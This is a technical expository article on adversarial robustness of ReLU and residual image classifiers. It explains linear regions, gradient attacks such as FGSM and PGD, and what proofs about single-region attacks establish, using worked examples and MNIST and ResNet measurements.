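# Adversarial robustness and linear regions: what proofs about ReLU networks establish and what attacks on deep residual networks show

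## What is a linear region, and what counts as a successful attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a machine-learning model's answer. Usually the model is a neural network that classifies images, and the attacker shifts the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that the network assigns it to another class. Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, named after the rectified linear unit, a function that returns max(0, z) for an input z. This function has two straight pieces, so a network with no other nonlinearity also consists of straight pieces, possibly a huge number of them. On each piece, called a linear region, the outputs are affine functions of the input, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. This makes it possible to calculate exactly which small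 change does the most damage within a region, and several theorems about adversarial examples start there. Whether these theorems explain real attacks depends on how big the regions are and on what counts as a successful attack.

### Pockets or straight lines

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that x + r is still a valid image and the network labels it l. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for label l, and tuned the weight by line search. The method found such a change for every image and network they tried. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (on a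 scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Gaussian noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of those images.

Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear classifier with no hidden layer fell to zero accuracy at a distortion of 0.062. This result fits poorly with their picture of adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and with early explanations that blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

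Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that too much linearity causes adversarial examples. Adding a perturbation η to the input x changes a linear score w·x by w·η. If each of the n coordinates of η can be at most ε in size, the change is largest when η = ε sign(w). It then equals ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|, or εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The change therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each coordinate stays at ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so with weights of size 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per coordinate, this perturbation moves the score by about 5.9. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically moves it by about 0.015 because its contributions mostly cancel, which is why random noise is a poor attack.

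This argument is incomplete, because a large change in the score flips the label only if it exceeds the score's initial lead, and that lead can also grow with n. High dimension makes it easy for adversarial examples to exist but does not guarantee them, so experiments had to show that they occur. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after a perturbation of ε = 0.25, and a maxout network (another piecewise linear type) misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images at the same ε. That is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes are easy to see, though Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits.

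The attack uses only the gradient at x, so its success is evidence that the gradient remains informative some distance from x. It is much weaker evidence that the network is exactly linear over that distance. Checking that requires examining the linear regions themselves.

### The affine map on one region

A fully connected ReLU network with L hidden layers computes, layer by layer,

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \max(0, z^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(0)} = x,$$

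and ends with $f(x) = W^{(L+1)}h^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}$. The entries of f(x), one per class, are the logits, and the label is the class with the largest logit. Classifiers usually pass the logits through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities, but this keeps their order and so has no effect on the label.

The activation pattern of x is the list of which ReLUs are on (positive input) and which are off. Write it as a diagonal matrix $D^{(l)}$ for each layer, with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Multiplying by this mask does exactly what the ReLUs do at x. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use this to write the whole network as

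$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where a collects the biases after the later layers have acted on them. Any other input with the same pattern has the same masks, hence the same V and a. The set of all such inputs is the linear region, and the rows of V are the gradients of the logits everywhere inside it.

As long as the earlier layers keep their activation pattern, the input to each ReLU is an affine function of x, so the ReLU stays on (or off) where one linear inequality holds. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) conclude in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that a region is a convex polyhedron with at most one face per ReLU. Convexity helps when checking an attack, because if x and x + δ share an activation pattern, so does every point on the line segment between them. Two neighbouring regions can by coincidence have the same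 V and a, in which case the network is linear across the border even though the pattern changes.

The maximum number of linear regions a network can have depends heavily on its depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a lower bound on this maximum that grows exponentially with the number of layers. For two inputs and three layers of four ReLUs, the bound is 176 regions, whereas a single layer of twelve ReLUs gives at most 79. These figures concern the maximum over all possible weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that networks at initialisation fall far short of this maximum, with the average number of regions along a line growing only in proportion to the number of neurons. It also finds that the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary shrinks like one over the number of neurons, so this distance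 is already short in large networks.

### Residual networks are piecewise linear too

A composition of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes, so the question for any architecture is whether each part qualifies. Convolutions do, since they are linear maps with shared weights. The residual networks of He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, add a skip connection around every few layers. A block with input u computes F(u) + u, where F typically has two weight layers with a ReLU in between, and a further ReLU follows the addition. On one region, and leaving out biases, the block is the matrix

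$$D_2\,(W_2 D_1 W_1 + I).$$

The identity matrix I represents the skip connection. The outer mask D₂ also multiplies I, so a ReLU that is off after the addition blocks the skip path at that coordinate. Where the number of channels changes, a linear projection can replace I.

Batch normalisation needs more care. He and colleagues place it after every convolution, and during training it rescales each activation by the mean and variance of the current batch, so that the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. At test time this dependence is gone. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, then use fixed estimates of the mean μ and variance σ², and the operation on an activation u becomes

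$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,u + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right),$$

with learned constants γ and β and a small constant ϵ that keeps the denominator away from zero. This is affine, and one can fold it into the convolution before it. The version for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also has a max-pooling layer, which returns the largest of several neighbouring values. That is piecewise linear as well, provided the activation pattern also records which value was the largest. A residual network with 152 layers is therefore, at test time, exactly affine on each of its regions.

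### Attacks and how to score them

Papers usually measure the size of a perturbation δ in one of two norms. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in colour, 3,072 coordinates) changes by ε, the l∞ size is ε and the l2 size is about 55ε. A region's size in one norm therefore can't be compared with an attack's size in the other without a conversion.

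For an input x with correct label y, the logit margin is

$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{s\neq y} f_s(x),$$

which is positive when the network is right. An adversarial example is then a point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and a negative margin, for an x whose own margin is positive.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues carries the dot-product argument over to a nonlinear network. It treats the loss L as if it were linear around x and takes the best step for that linear function:

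$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

For logistic regression this is exactly the worst perturbation in the l∞ box. For a deep network it is a guess. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

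The step α is smaller than ε, and Π moves the point back into the allowed set if it leaves (for an l∞ box, by clipping each coordinate). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD never reaches.

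The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose label the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attack. A network with 90% ordinary accuracy and a 40% attack success rate therefore has a robust accuracy of 54%. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, with a proof that no perturbation of the stated size changes the label it assigns.

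The true robustness of a network is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. It lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is an upper bound because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, and certified accuracy is a lower bound because a proof method can fail on a robust input if its bounds are too crude. Both can be far from the true value. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, succeeded on 100% of images. Croce and colleagues found that networks trained on adversarial examples often get a certified accuracy of zero, even though they hold up well against attacks.

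### Three lengths

Much of the dispute over linear explanations comes down to comparing three distances from an input x, all in the same norm.

The region radius is the distance to the nearest boundary of x's linear region. Each ReLU contributes a hyperplane on which its input $z_j$ is zero, and the nearest one decides:

$$r_{\text{region}} = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

Here q = 2 for l2 perturbations and q = 1 for l∞ perturbations. Any smaller perturbation has sign stability, meaning that no ReLU switches. This condition is demanding because one switch among perhaps millions of ReLUs violates it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that in robustly trained networks, a significant fraction of ReLUs provably never switch under bounded perturbations, but sign stability requires this of every ReLU.

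The gradient gives a predicted distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes. For current label c it is

$$r_{\text{pred}} = \min_{s\neq c} \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_s(x)\|_q},$$

the logit gap divided by the rate at which the best small step closes it. The true distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that really changes the label.

A toy network with one input, two ReLUs and two classes shows how the predicted distance to an adversarial example can differ from the true distance. Its margin is M(x) = 3 − max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1), and the starting point is x = 0.5. Between 0 and 1 the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the region radius is 0.5. The margin at the starting point is 2.5 with slope −1, so the predicted distance is 2.5. But beyond x = 1 the second ReLU switches on, the slope steepens to −3, and the margin reaches zero at x =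 5/3, a true distance of about 1.17. If the coefficient −2 is changed to +1, the region and the prediction stay the same, but the margin stays at 2 beyond x = 1 and there is no adversarial example at any distance. Information from inside a region determines the true distance only when the predicted distance is no larger than the region radius.

Researchers usually can't compute the true distance for large networks, so they use attacks to find an upper bound on it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that steps to the predicted boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average perturbation was about 0.2% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that difference comes from the choice of norm, since FGSM aims for a small l∞ change. DeepFool is not guaranteed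 to find the shortest perturbation.

The prediction can also be accurate far outside the region when the network is locally linear, meaning that the gradient changes little across a ball around x even though the ball contains many regions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that wide two-layer networks with random weights behave this way, and they regard their result as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis. But local linearity alone does not make a network fragile. Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient can be small, which puts the predicted boundary far away.

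### Four different claims

A statement that an attack "works" at an input x with allowed size ε can mean several things, and so can a statement that it does not:

- The loss rises: L(x + δ, y) > L(x, y) for the δ that the attack computes.
- The label changes: the margin is positive at x and negative at x + δ, for that same δ.
- An adversarial example exists: some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes the margin negative, whether or not anyone can find it.
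- No adversarial example exists: the margin stays positive for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A rise in the loss is the easiest kind of success to prove, and inside a single region the proof takes only a few lines, but the loss can rise without changing the predicted label. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) rises about fiftyfold, yet the prediction is still correct. With three or more classes, the label can even change while the loss falls. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, and a perturbation changes these to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the prediction is now wrong.

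An attack that changes the label proves that an adversarial example exists, because it has produced one. However, a proof that an example exists may not show how to find it, and a thousand failed attacks do not prove that there is none. Theorems about random networks typically fix one input and hold with high probability over the draw of the weights. Such a theorem allows for exceptional inputs and does not cover weights trained on data.

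## What can be proved about an attack that stays inside one linear region?

Inside one linear region, a ReLU network is a linear classifier, so it is possible to prove what an attack does. Dou, Osher and Wang (2018) did this for FGSM in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*. They write in the abstract that, within a specific regime, FGSM "can fool any convolutional neural nets (CNN) with ReLU activation". Their theorems prove a weaker result, that the loss does not fall, and a step small enough to satisfy their conditions may well leave the label unchanged.

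### Keeping every ReLU on its side

The proof first needs the attack to stay in the region. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose neuron j receives the input w_j·x. (Dou and colleagues leave out biases, which make no difference to the argument.) If a perturbation δ changes each coordinate by at most ε, the neuron's input changes by

$$|w_j\cdot\delta| \le \sum_i |w_{ji}|\,|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\|w_j\|_1 .$$

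The neuron cannot switch if this is less than |w_j·x|. Sign stability therefore holds for the whole layer when

$$\varepsilon < \min_j \frac{|w_j\cdot x|}{\|w_j\|_1},$$

which is the l∞ region radius of a one-layer network. This limit is exact, because at any larger ε an attacker can switch the neuron with the smallest ratio by moving every pixel against its weights. Dou and colleagues use a cruder limit, the smallest |w_j·x| in the layer divided by the largest l1 norm in the layer. Suppose one neuron has input 1 and l1 norm 10, and another has input 0.1 and l1 norm 0.5. The exact limit is 0.1 and the cruder one is 0.01. The cruder limit is safe but can be far too strict.

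For deeper networks, the theorem assumes that no ReLU switches, which is enough for the proof. The paper also gives a formula for how small ε has to be, but the formula is wrong. For each layer, it divides the smallest input to a neuron by the largest l1 norm in that layer, then takes the smallest result over all layers. This assumes that a change of size ε in the image still has size ε when it reaches a deeper layer, but the earlier layers can magnify it.

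The formula fails on a small example network. The first layer multiplies both inputs by 10, the second computes their difference in both directions, and the output layer adds the two ReLU outputs to get one logit and negates the sum to get the other. The logits are then 10|x₁ − x₂| and −10|x₁ − x₂|. At x = (1, 0.9) they are 1 and −1, and the formula allows any ε below 0.5, but the true region radius is 0.05. An FGSM step of 0.4 against the first class lands at (0.6, 1.3), where the logits are 7 and −7, so the attack makes the network more confident in the correct answer. Dividing by the product of the norms of all layers up to the current one corrects the formula, which then gives exactly 0.05 for this example.

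### Why the loss cannot fall

Once the activation pattern is fixed, the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, and the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

$$L(x,y) = \log\sum_s e^{f_s(x)} - f_y(x).$$

The first term is a convex function of the logits and the second is linear. A convex function of an affine function is convex, so the loss is convex in x throughout the region. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the matrix of second derivatives explicitly. In the notation used here it is

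$$H = V^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)V,$$

where p holds the class probabilities. For any direction u, the curvature uᵀHu is the variance of the rates at which the logits change along u, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance is never negative, so the loss never curves downwards.

A convex function lies above its tangents. Writing g for the gradient of the loss at x, this gives

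$$L(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\,y) \;\ge\; L(x,y) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

So as long as FGSM stays in the region, the loss rises by at least as much as the gradient predicts. Dou and colleagues prove the weaker statement that the loss does not fall. They apply Jensen's inequality to the exponentials in the softmax, which is another way of using the same convexity. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) shows more generally that any convex, continuously differentiable loss, not just cross-entropy, on top of piecewise affine layers is convex in the input on each piece.

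The convexity holds only within the region. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that the Hessian is positive semidefinite almost everywhere, but notes that the loss as a whole is still not convex. In the counterexample above, for instance, the loss along the FGSM path rises from 0.13 to 0.69 at ε = 0.05, where the second-layer ReLUs switch, and then falls towards zero.

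### Three classes, and steps towards a target

With two classes, the gradient of the loss inside a region always points along the difference between the two rows of V. Its length changes as the probabilities change, but its signs do not. With more classes the gradient is a weighted sum,

$$g = \sum_{s\neq y} p_s\,(v_s - v_y),$$

where v_s is the row of V for class s. The weights p_s change from point to point, so the signs of g can change too, even though V stays the same.

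This can make FGSM miss an adversarial example inside the region where the theorem applies. Consider a linear classifier with a single input x and three classes. The correct class has logit 0, class A has logit x − 1 and class B has logit −3x − 2.4. There are no ReLUs, so the whole line is one region. At x = 0, class A contributes slightly more to the loss gradient than class B does, so FGSM moves right. With ε = 0.9 the loss rises from 0.38 to 0.65, as it must, but the correct class still leads A by 0.1. If the attack had moved left to x = −0.9, class B would have won by 0.3. The gradient changes sign at about x = −0.075, so an attack that started slightly to the left of that point would have succeeded. An attacker can avoid this failure by treating each wrong class s separately and stepping along the signs of v_s − v_y. From x = 0, the predicted distances are then 1 for A and 0.8 for B,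 and both are correct.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and steps in a direction that initially lowers its loss L(x, t). Convexity is less helpful here because it limits how far the loss can drop, and a long step can pass the minimum to where the loss rises again. In the same classifier, suppose the attack starts at x = 2, where A has the largest logit, and targets the class with logit 0. A step of 2 reaches x = 0, where the target class has the largest logit. A step of 3.2 reaches x = −1.2, where B has the largest logit and the target's loss is 1.49, up from 1.31 at the start.

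Dou and colleagues rule out overshooting by requiring the loss gradient to have the same signs at the end of the step as at the start. The untargeted theorem, applied backwards from the end point, then shows that the target's loss has not risen. For a linear classifier with matrix V, the signs stay the same if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{\|V\|_\infty}\,\min_i \log\!\left(1+\frac{|g_i|}{\sum_s p_s|v_{si}-v_{ti}|}\right),$$

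where g is now the gradient of the target's loss and ‖V‖∞ is the largest l1 norm of any row. The fraction can't exceed 1, by the triangle inequality, so the right-hand side is at most 0.69/‖V‖∞ and no logit can change by more than 0.69. The ratio between two class probabilities then changes by less than a factor of four. If the network gives its current class more than four times the probability of the target, a step that satisfies this condition provably fails to reach the target. Typical image classifiers are much more confident than that on most images.

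For a ReLU network, this limit applies in addition to sign stability, and V is the region's matrix. The targeted theorem for deeper networks assumes only that no ReLU switches, but it also needs this limit, because the problem is the same linear one within each region.

### From a higher loss to a changed label

Dou and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, again on a linear classifier. The attack minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a weight c times the amount by which the target's logit trails the largest one. They show that for small enough c, the target's probability does not fall relative to the original class's. Their proof also shows that the original class keeps the largest logit under this condition, so the theorem covers only cases where the attack fails to change the label.

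| Attack | Network | Condition | Proved conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | linear | none | loss does not fall |
| Untargeted FGSM | ReLU | no ReLU switches | loss does not fall |
| Targeted FGSM | linear | gradient keeps its signs | target's probability does not fall |
| Targeted FGSM | ReLU | both of the above | target's probability does not fall |
| Carlini–Wagner l2, simplified | linear | small c | target gains relative to the original class; label stays the same |

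None of these results proves that the label changes. A step inside the region can change the label if the predicted distance to the decision boundary is smaller than the region radius. In that case, a step along the signs of v_s − v_y changes the label if its size is between that distance and the radius, where s is the class with the nearest predicted boundary. With two classes, this is the FGSM step.

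If the predicted distance is larger than the region radius, no perturbation smaller than the region radius changes the label. The theorems guarantee that a "sufficiently small" step raises the loss, but for any correctly classified image that is not exactly on the decision boundary, no sufficiently small step changes the label.

### The experiments on ResNet-56

Dou and colleagues tested these attacks on ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They plot its accuracy under single-step FGSM and report that it falls steadily as ε grows, for ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.02, about 5 of 255 grey levels, repeating the step makes the attack stronger. They then tried to make the network classify cat images as dogs using ten targeted steps, capping the total change to any pixel at 0.1. The success rate rose with the step size up to 0.015 and then fell. They give a numerical success rate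 only for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which made the network classify 750 of 1,000 cat images as dogs.

They present the curves as confirmation of the theorems, but the curves measure accuracy and success rates, which the theorems do not cover. The rise in the cat-to-dog curve also has a simpler explanation. Ten steps of size ε can move a pixel by 10ε, so until the cap takes effect at ε = 0.01, a larger step also allows a larger total perturbation. That alone should produce more successes, whatever the linear regions look like.

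The paper does not check whether these step sizes satisfy the bound, and it is very unlikely that they do. ResNet-56 has roughly 530,000 ReLUs for a CIFAR-10 image, and all of them would have to keep their signs. The first layer alone has 16,384. As a rough estimate, suppose the ratio of input size to l1 norm were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across that layer. A perturbation of 0.02 could then switch any one of about 330 of its ReLUs. FGSM moves the pixels in only one direction, so it would not switch all 330, but to stay inside the region it would have to switch none of them, and none of the vulnerable ReLUs in the 54 ReLU layers that follow.

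The formula for ε also assumes a plain chain of layers, so it doesn't account for the skip connections or batch normalisation in ResNet-56, although the sign condition still applies. The experiments therefore show that FGSM can fool a residual network at these step sizes, but they provide no evidence that it does so by staying inside a linear region.

### A network with two ReLUs

A two-dimensional example shows how much can change once a single ReLU switches. Let

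$$f(x) = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) + 3\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) - 1.5,$$

with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative, and start at x = (1, 0.8), where f = 0.9. The two ReLUs receive 1.8 and 0.2. Both have weights with l1 norm 2, so the ratios are 0.9 and 0.1 and the region radius is 0.10. The gradient of f is (4, −2), with l1 norm 6, so the gradient predicts a changed label at 0.9/6 = 0.15. This is already outside the region.

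FGSM lowers the first coordinate by ε and raises the second by ε. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 1.8 and the difference x₁ − x₂ shrinks by 2ε. At ε = 0.10 the difference reaches zero, the second ReLU switches off and f is 0.3. Moving further in this direction does not change f.

| ε | f predicted by the gradient | f after FGSM | lowest f within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
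| 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The nearest point where f reaches zero is (0.75, 0.75), at an l∞ distance of 0.25, so for perturbation limits between 0.15 and 0.25 the gradient predicts an adversarial example that does not exist. Above 0.25 there is one, but FGSM does not find it at any step size. FGSM still raises the logistic loss from 0.34 to 0.55, so anyone who measured only the loss would count the attack as successful.

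PGD does find it, because it recomputes the gradient after leaving the first region. With steps of 0.01, it follows the same path as FGSM for ten steps, to (0.9, 0.9). There the second ReLU switches off, the gradient becomes (1, 1), and both coordinates start to fall. About fifteen steps later PGD reaches (0.75, 0.75), and it changes the label if ε is large enough for it to go any further.

This trouble arises only with more than one ReLU. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) shows that the lowest value of a single ReLU max(0, w·x) under l∞ perturbations of size up to ε is max(0, w·x − ε‖w‖₁), for every ε, whether or not the ReLU switches. With several ReLUs, the best perturbation depends on which of them are on, off or exactly at zero at the perturbed point. In the example, the second ReLU is exactly at zero at (0.75,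 0.75). For l2 perturbations, the paper gives an explicit formula in terms of these three groups. Here it gives the same point, at an l2 distance of 0.255, whereas the gradient predicts 0.201.

The right answer can also be found from the first region alone, by searching it for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Croce and Hein (2018) do in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. Because the region is a polyhedron, this search is a linear program for l∞ or l1 perturbations and a convex quadratic program for l2, and standard solvers can handle both. In the example, the region of x is the set where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the program returns (0.75, 0.75), on the edge of the region. The region radius is only 0.10, but the region extends much further in other directions. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*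 (2019) shows pairs of traffic-sign images that look quite different but lie in the same region.

Searching only the first region often fails to find the closest adversarial example, because the decision boundary may not cross that region or a closer example may lie in another. Croce and Hein therefore repeat the calculation in other regions, which they pick by sampling random points near the best example found so far. On two small MNIST networks, where they could compute the exact optimum, this method found the smallest l2 perturbation for all 50 test images. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 12% and 14% longer than the smallest ones on the two networks, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's were 3% and 7% longer. In its worst case, each of these two attacks produced a perturbation at least 45% longer than the smallest one.

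### Crossing boundaries with a few coordinates

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, also start from the linear map on one region, but they continue across as many boundaries as necessary. They count how many coordinates change (the L0 or Hamming distance) and put no limit on how much each one changes. They claim that in a network with m classes, changing about m coordinates is enough to make the network assign any input to any class.

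Suppose the attacker may change only m of the n coordinates. On one region, the m logits then depend on these coordinates through an m × m matrix. If the matrix is invertible, the attacker can produce any small change in the logits by solving a linear system. The attack uses this repeatedly:

1. Pick any input that the network assigns to the target class, and draw a straight line to it from the original image.
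2. Record the logits along this line. They trace a path in m dimensions that consists of straight pieces.
3. Go back to the original image and follow the same path of logits by changing only the chosen m coordinates.
4. At each region boundary, compute the new matrix and continue until the logits equal those of the target input.

The changed image then has exactly the same logits as the target input, and so the same label, but differs from the original in at most m coordinates. The attack may change the same pixel thousands of times, and that pixel still counts only once. The argument therefore works only for L0, since many small changes can add up to a large one in the l2 or l∞ norm. Shamir and colleagues list the l2 case as an open question.

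The argument needs strong assumptions. It assumes that inputs can take any real value, so a pixel may go far outside the range from black to white, and that the attacker knows all the weights and computes with infinite precision. It also assumes that the region boundaries are in general position, meaning that they do not meet in coincidental ways, and that all the m × m matrices are invertible. For invertibility, the paper relies on the fact that a random matrix is almost never singular. But if fewer than m ReLUs are on in some layer, the matrix is singular whatever the weights are, because that layer passes on fewer than m independent numbers. This is less likely when the layers are wide, but still possible.

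Even with invertible matrices, the path can get stuck. Just past a boundary, the new matrix may require a step straight back across it. Allowing one extra coordinate, for a total of m + 1, solves this by giving the attacker a choice of directions. The path may also take infinitely many shorter and shorter steps and converge to a point before the target. Shamir and colleagues do not rule this out, so they explain why such examples should exist and give a method that often finds them, but do not prove that it always does.

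They tried the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs and a test accuracy of 95.72%. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and did 1,000 randomised runs. Many runs failed to converge, but the successful ones turned an image of a 7 into each of the other nine digits. For the change from 7 to 3, all ten logits matched the target's to two decimal places. With 10 pixels they found no examples. These results fit the predicted m + 1 pixels, but matching all ten logits is much harder than changing the label. Other work cited in the paper changed the labels of most CIFAR-10 test images with a single pixel, though without choosing the new class.

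Two years later, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offered a different explanation, based on training, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They work with l2 perturbations and two classes, and do not cite the coordinate-counting argument. Natural images lie close to a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. On their account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The network develops steep gradients perpendicular to the surface, which make the predicted distance to the boundary short, and a short step in that direction crosses it.

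Experiments support this picture, but no theorem proves it. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary was already small before training, dropped during the first few epochs, and then fluctuated. PGD needed only slightly larger perturbations than usual when its steps were confined to directions perpendicular to an approximation of the image surface, but much larger ones when its steps were confined to the approximation itself.

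The two papers also lead to different expectations about adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The 2019 argument implies that this training should not affect whether adversarial examples with few changed pixels exist, since it changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linearity. In the 2021 model, the training deepens the dimples, so an attacker needs a larger l2 perturbation. Both can be true, because a perturbation can change few pixels and still be large in l2 norm.

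## How do the linear regions of trained networks compare in size with real attacks?

The single-region theorems are guaranteed to cover an attack only if it is smaller than the region radius. On a small trained MNIST network, the usual attack is at least 400 times larger than the typical radius. The evidence for residual networks is less direct, but it also suggests that attacks are larger than the region radius.

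### Computing the radius

The radius is the smallest ratio |z_j(x)| / ‖∇z_j(x)‖ over all ReLUs. The forward pass that classifies x also gives every z_j, so only the gradients need extra computation. The formula for a ReLU in a deep layer holds only while the earlier ReLUs keep their states. The radius is still correct, because no other ReLU switches on the straight path from x to the nearest boundary, so the formula for that boundary holds along the whole path.

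Back-propagation finds the gradient of one neuron at a time, which is slow for thousands of neurons. Lee and colleagues compute the gradients faster by freezing the activation pattern at x, which makes the whole network affine. They run this frozen network on an all-zero image and, for each pixel, on an image in which only that pixel is 1. Subtracting a neuron's value on the zero image from its value on a one-pixel image gives exactly its derivative with respect to that pixel. For D pixels this takes D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel.

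The earlier example network multiplies both inputs by 10 and then computes their difference. At x = (1, 0.9), a second-layer neuron receives 1. In the frozen network, the neuron receives 0 for the input (0, 0), 10 for (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1), so the gradient is (10, −10). The distance from x to the neuron's boundary is 1/20 = 0.05 in the l∞ norm, as before, and 1/14.1 = 0.07 in the l2 norm.

### Radii on MNIST

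Lee and colleagues measured radii for a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each. They also trained versions of it with a penalty that enlarges the regions. Maximising the radius directly works poorly, because only one ReLU per image determines it. Their penalty averages over all N ReLUs:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_j\Big(\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2^2 + C\max(0,\,1-|z_j(x)|)\Big).$$

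The first term shrinks the gradients, and the second pushes each ReLU's input to at least 1 away from zero. Both terms raise the ratio that defines the radius. The constants λ and C set the strength of the penalty. The table gives the results on the test images, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Median l1 radius | Median l2 radius | Largest l2 radius | Distinct regions among 10,000 images |
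|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| Penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| Penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The l1 radius is the easiest to picture, because the corners of an l1 ball are changes to a single pixel. For the median image in the ordinary network, changing one well-chosen pixel by 1.4 grey levels out of 255 is enough to switch a ReLU. This figure ignores the limits of the pixel range, such as that a black pixel can't get darker. Croce and colleagues include those limits when they compute such distances, which can only make the distances longer.

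Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST by changing each pixel by up to 0.25. A region's l∞ radius is at most its l2 radius, because no coordinate of a vector exceeds the vector's length. So at the median image, the attack is at least 400 times the region's l∞ radius in the ordinary network, and at least eight times in the network with the largest regions. The true factors are probably much higher, since with 784 pixels the l∞ radius can be up to 28 times smaller than the l2 radius.

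### The largest possible count and the typical count

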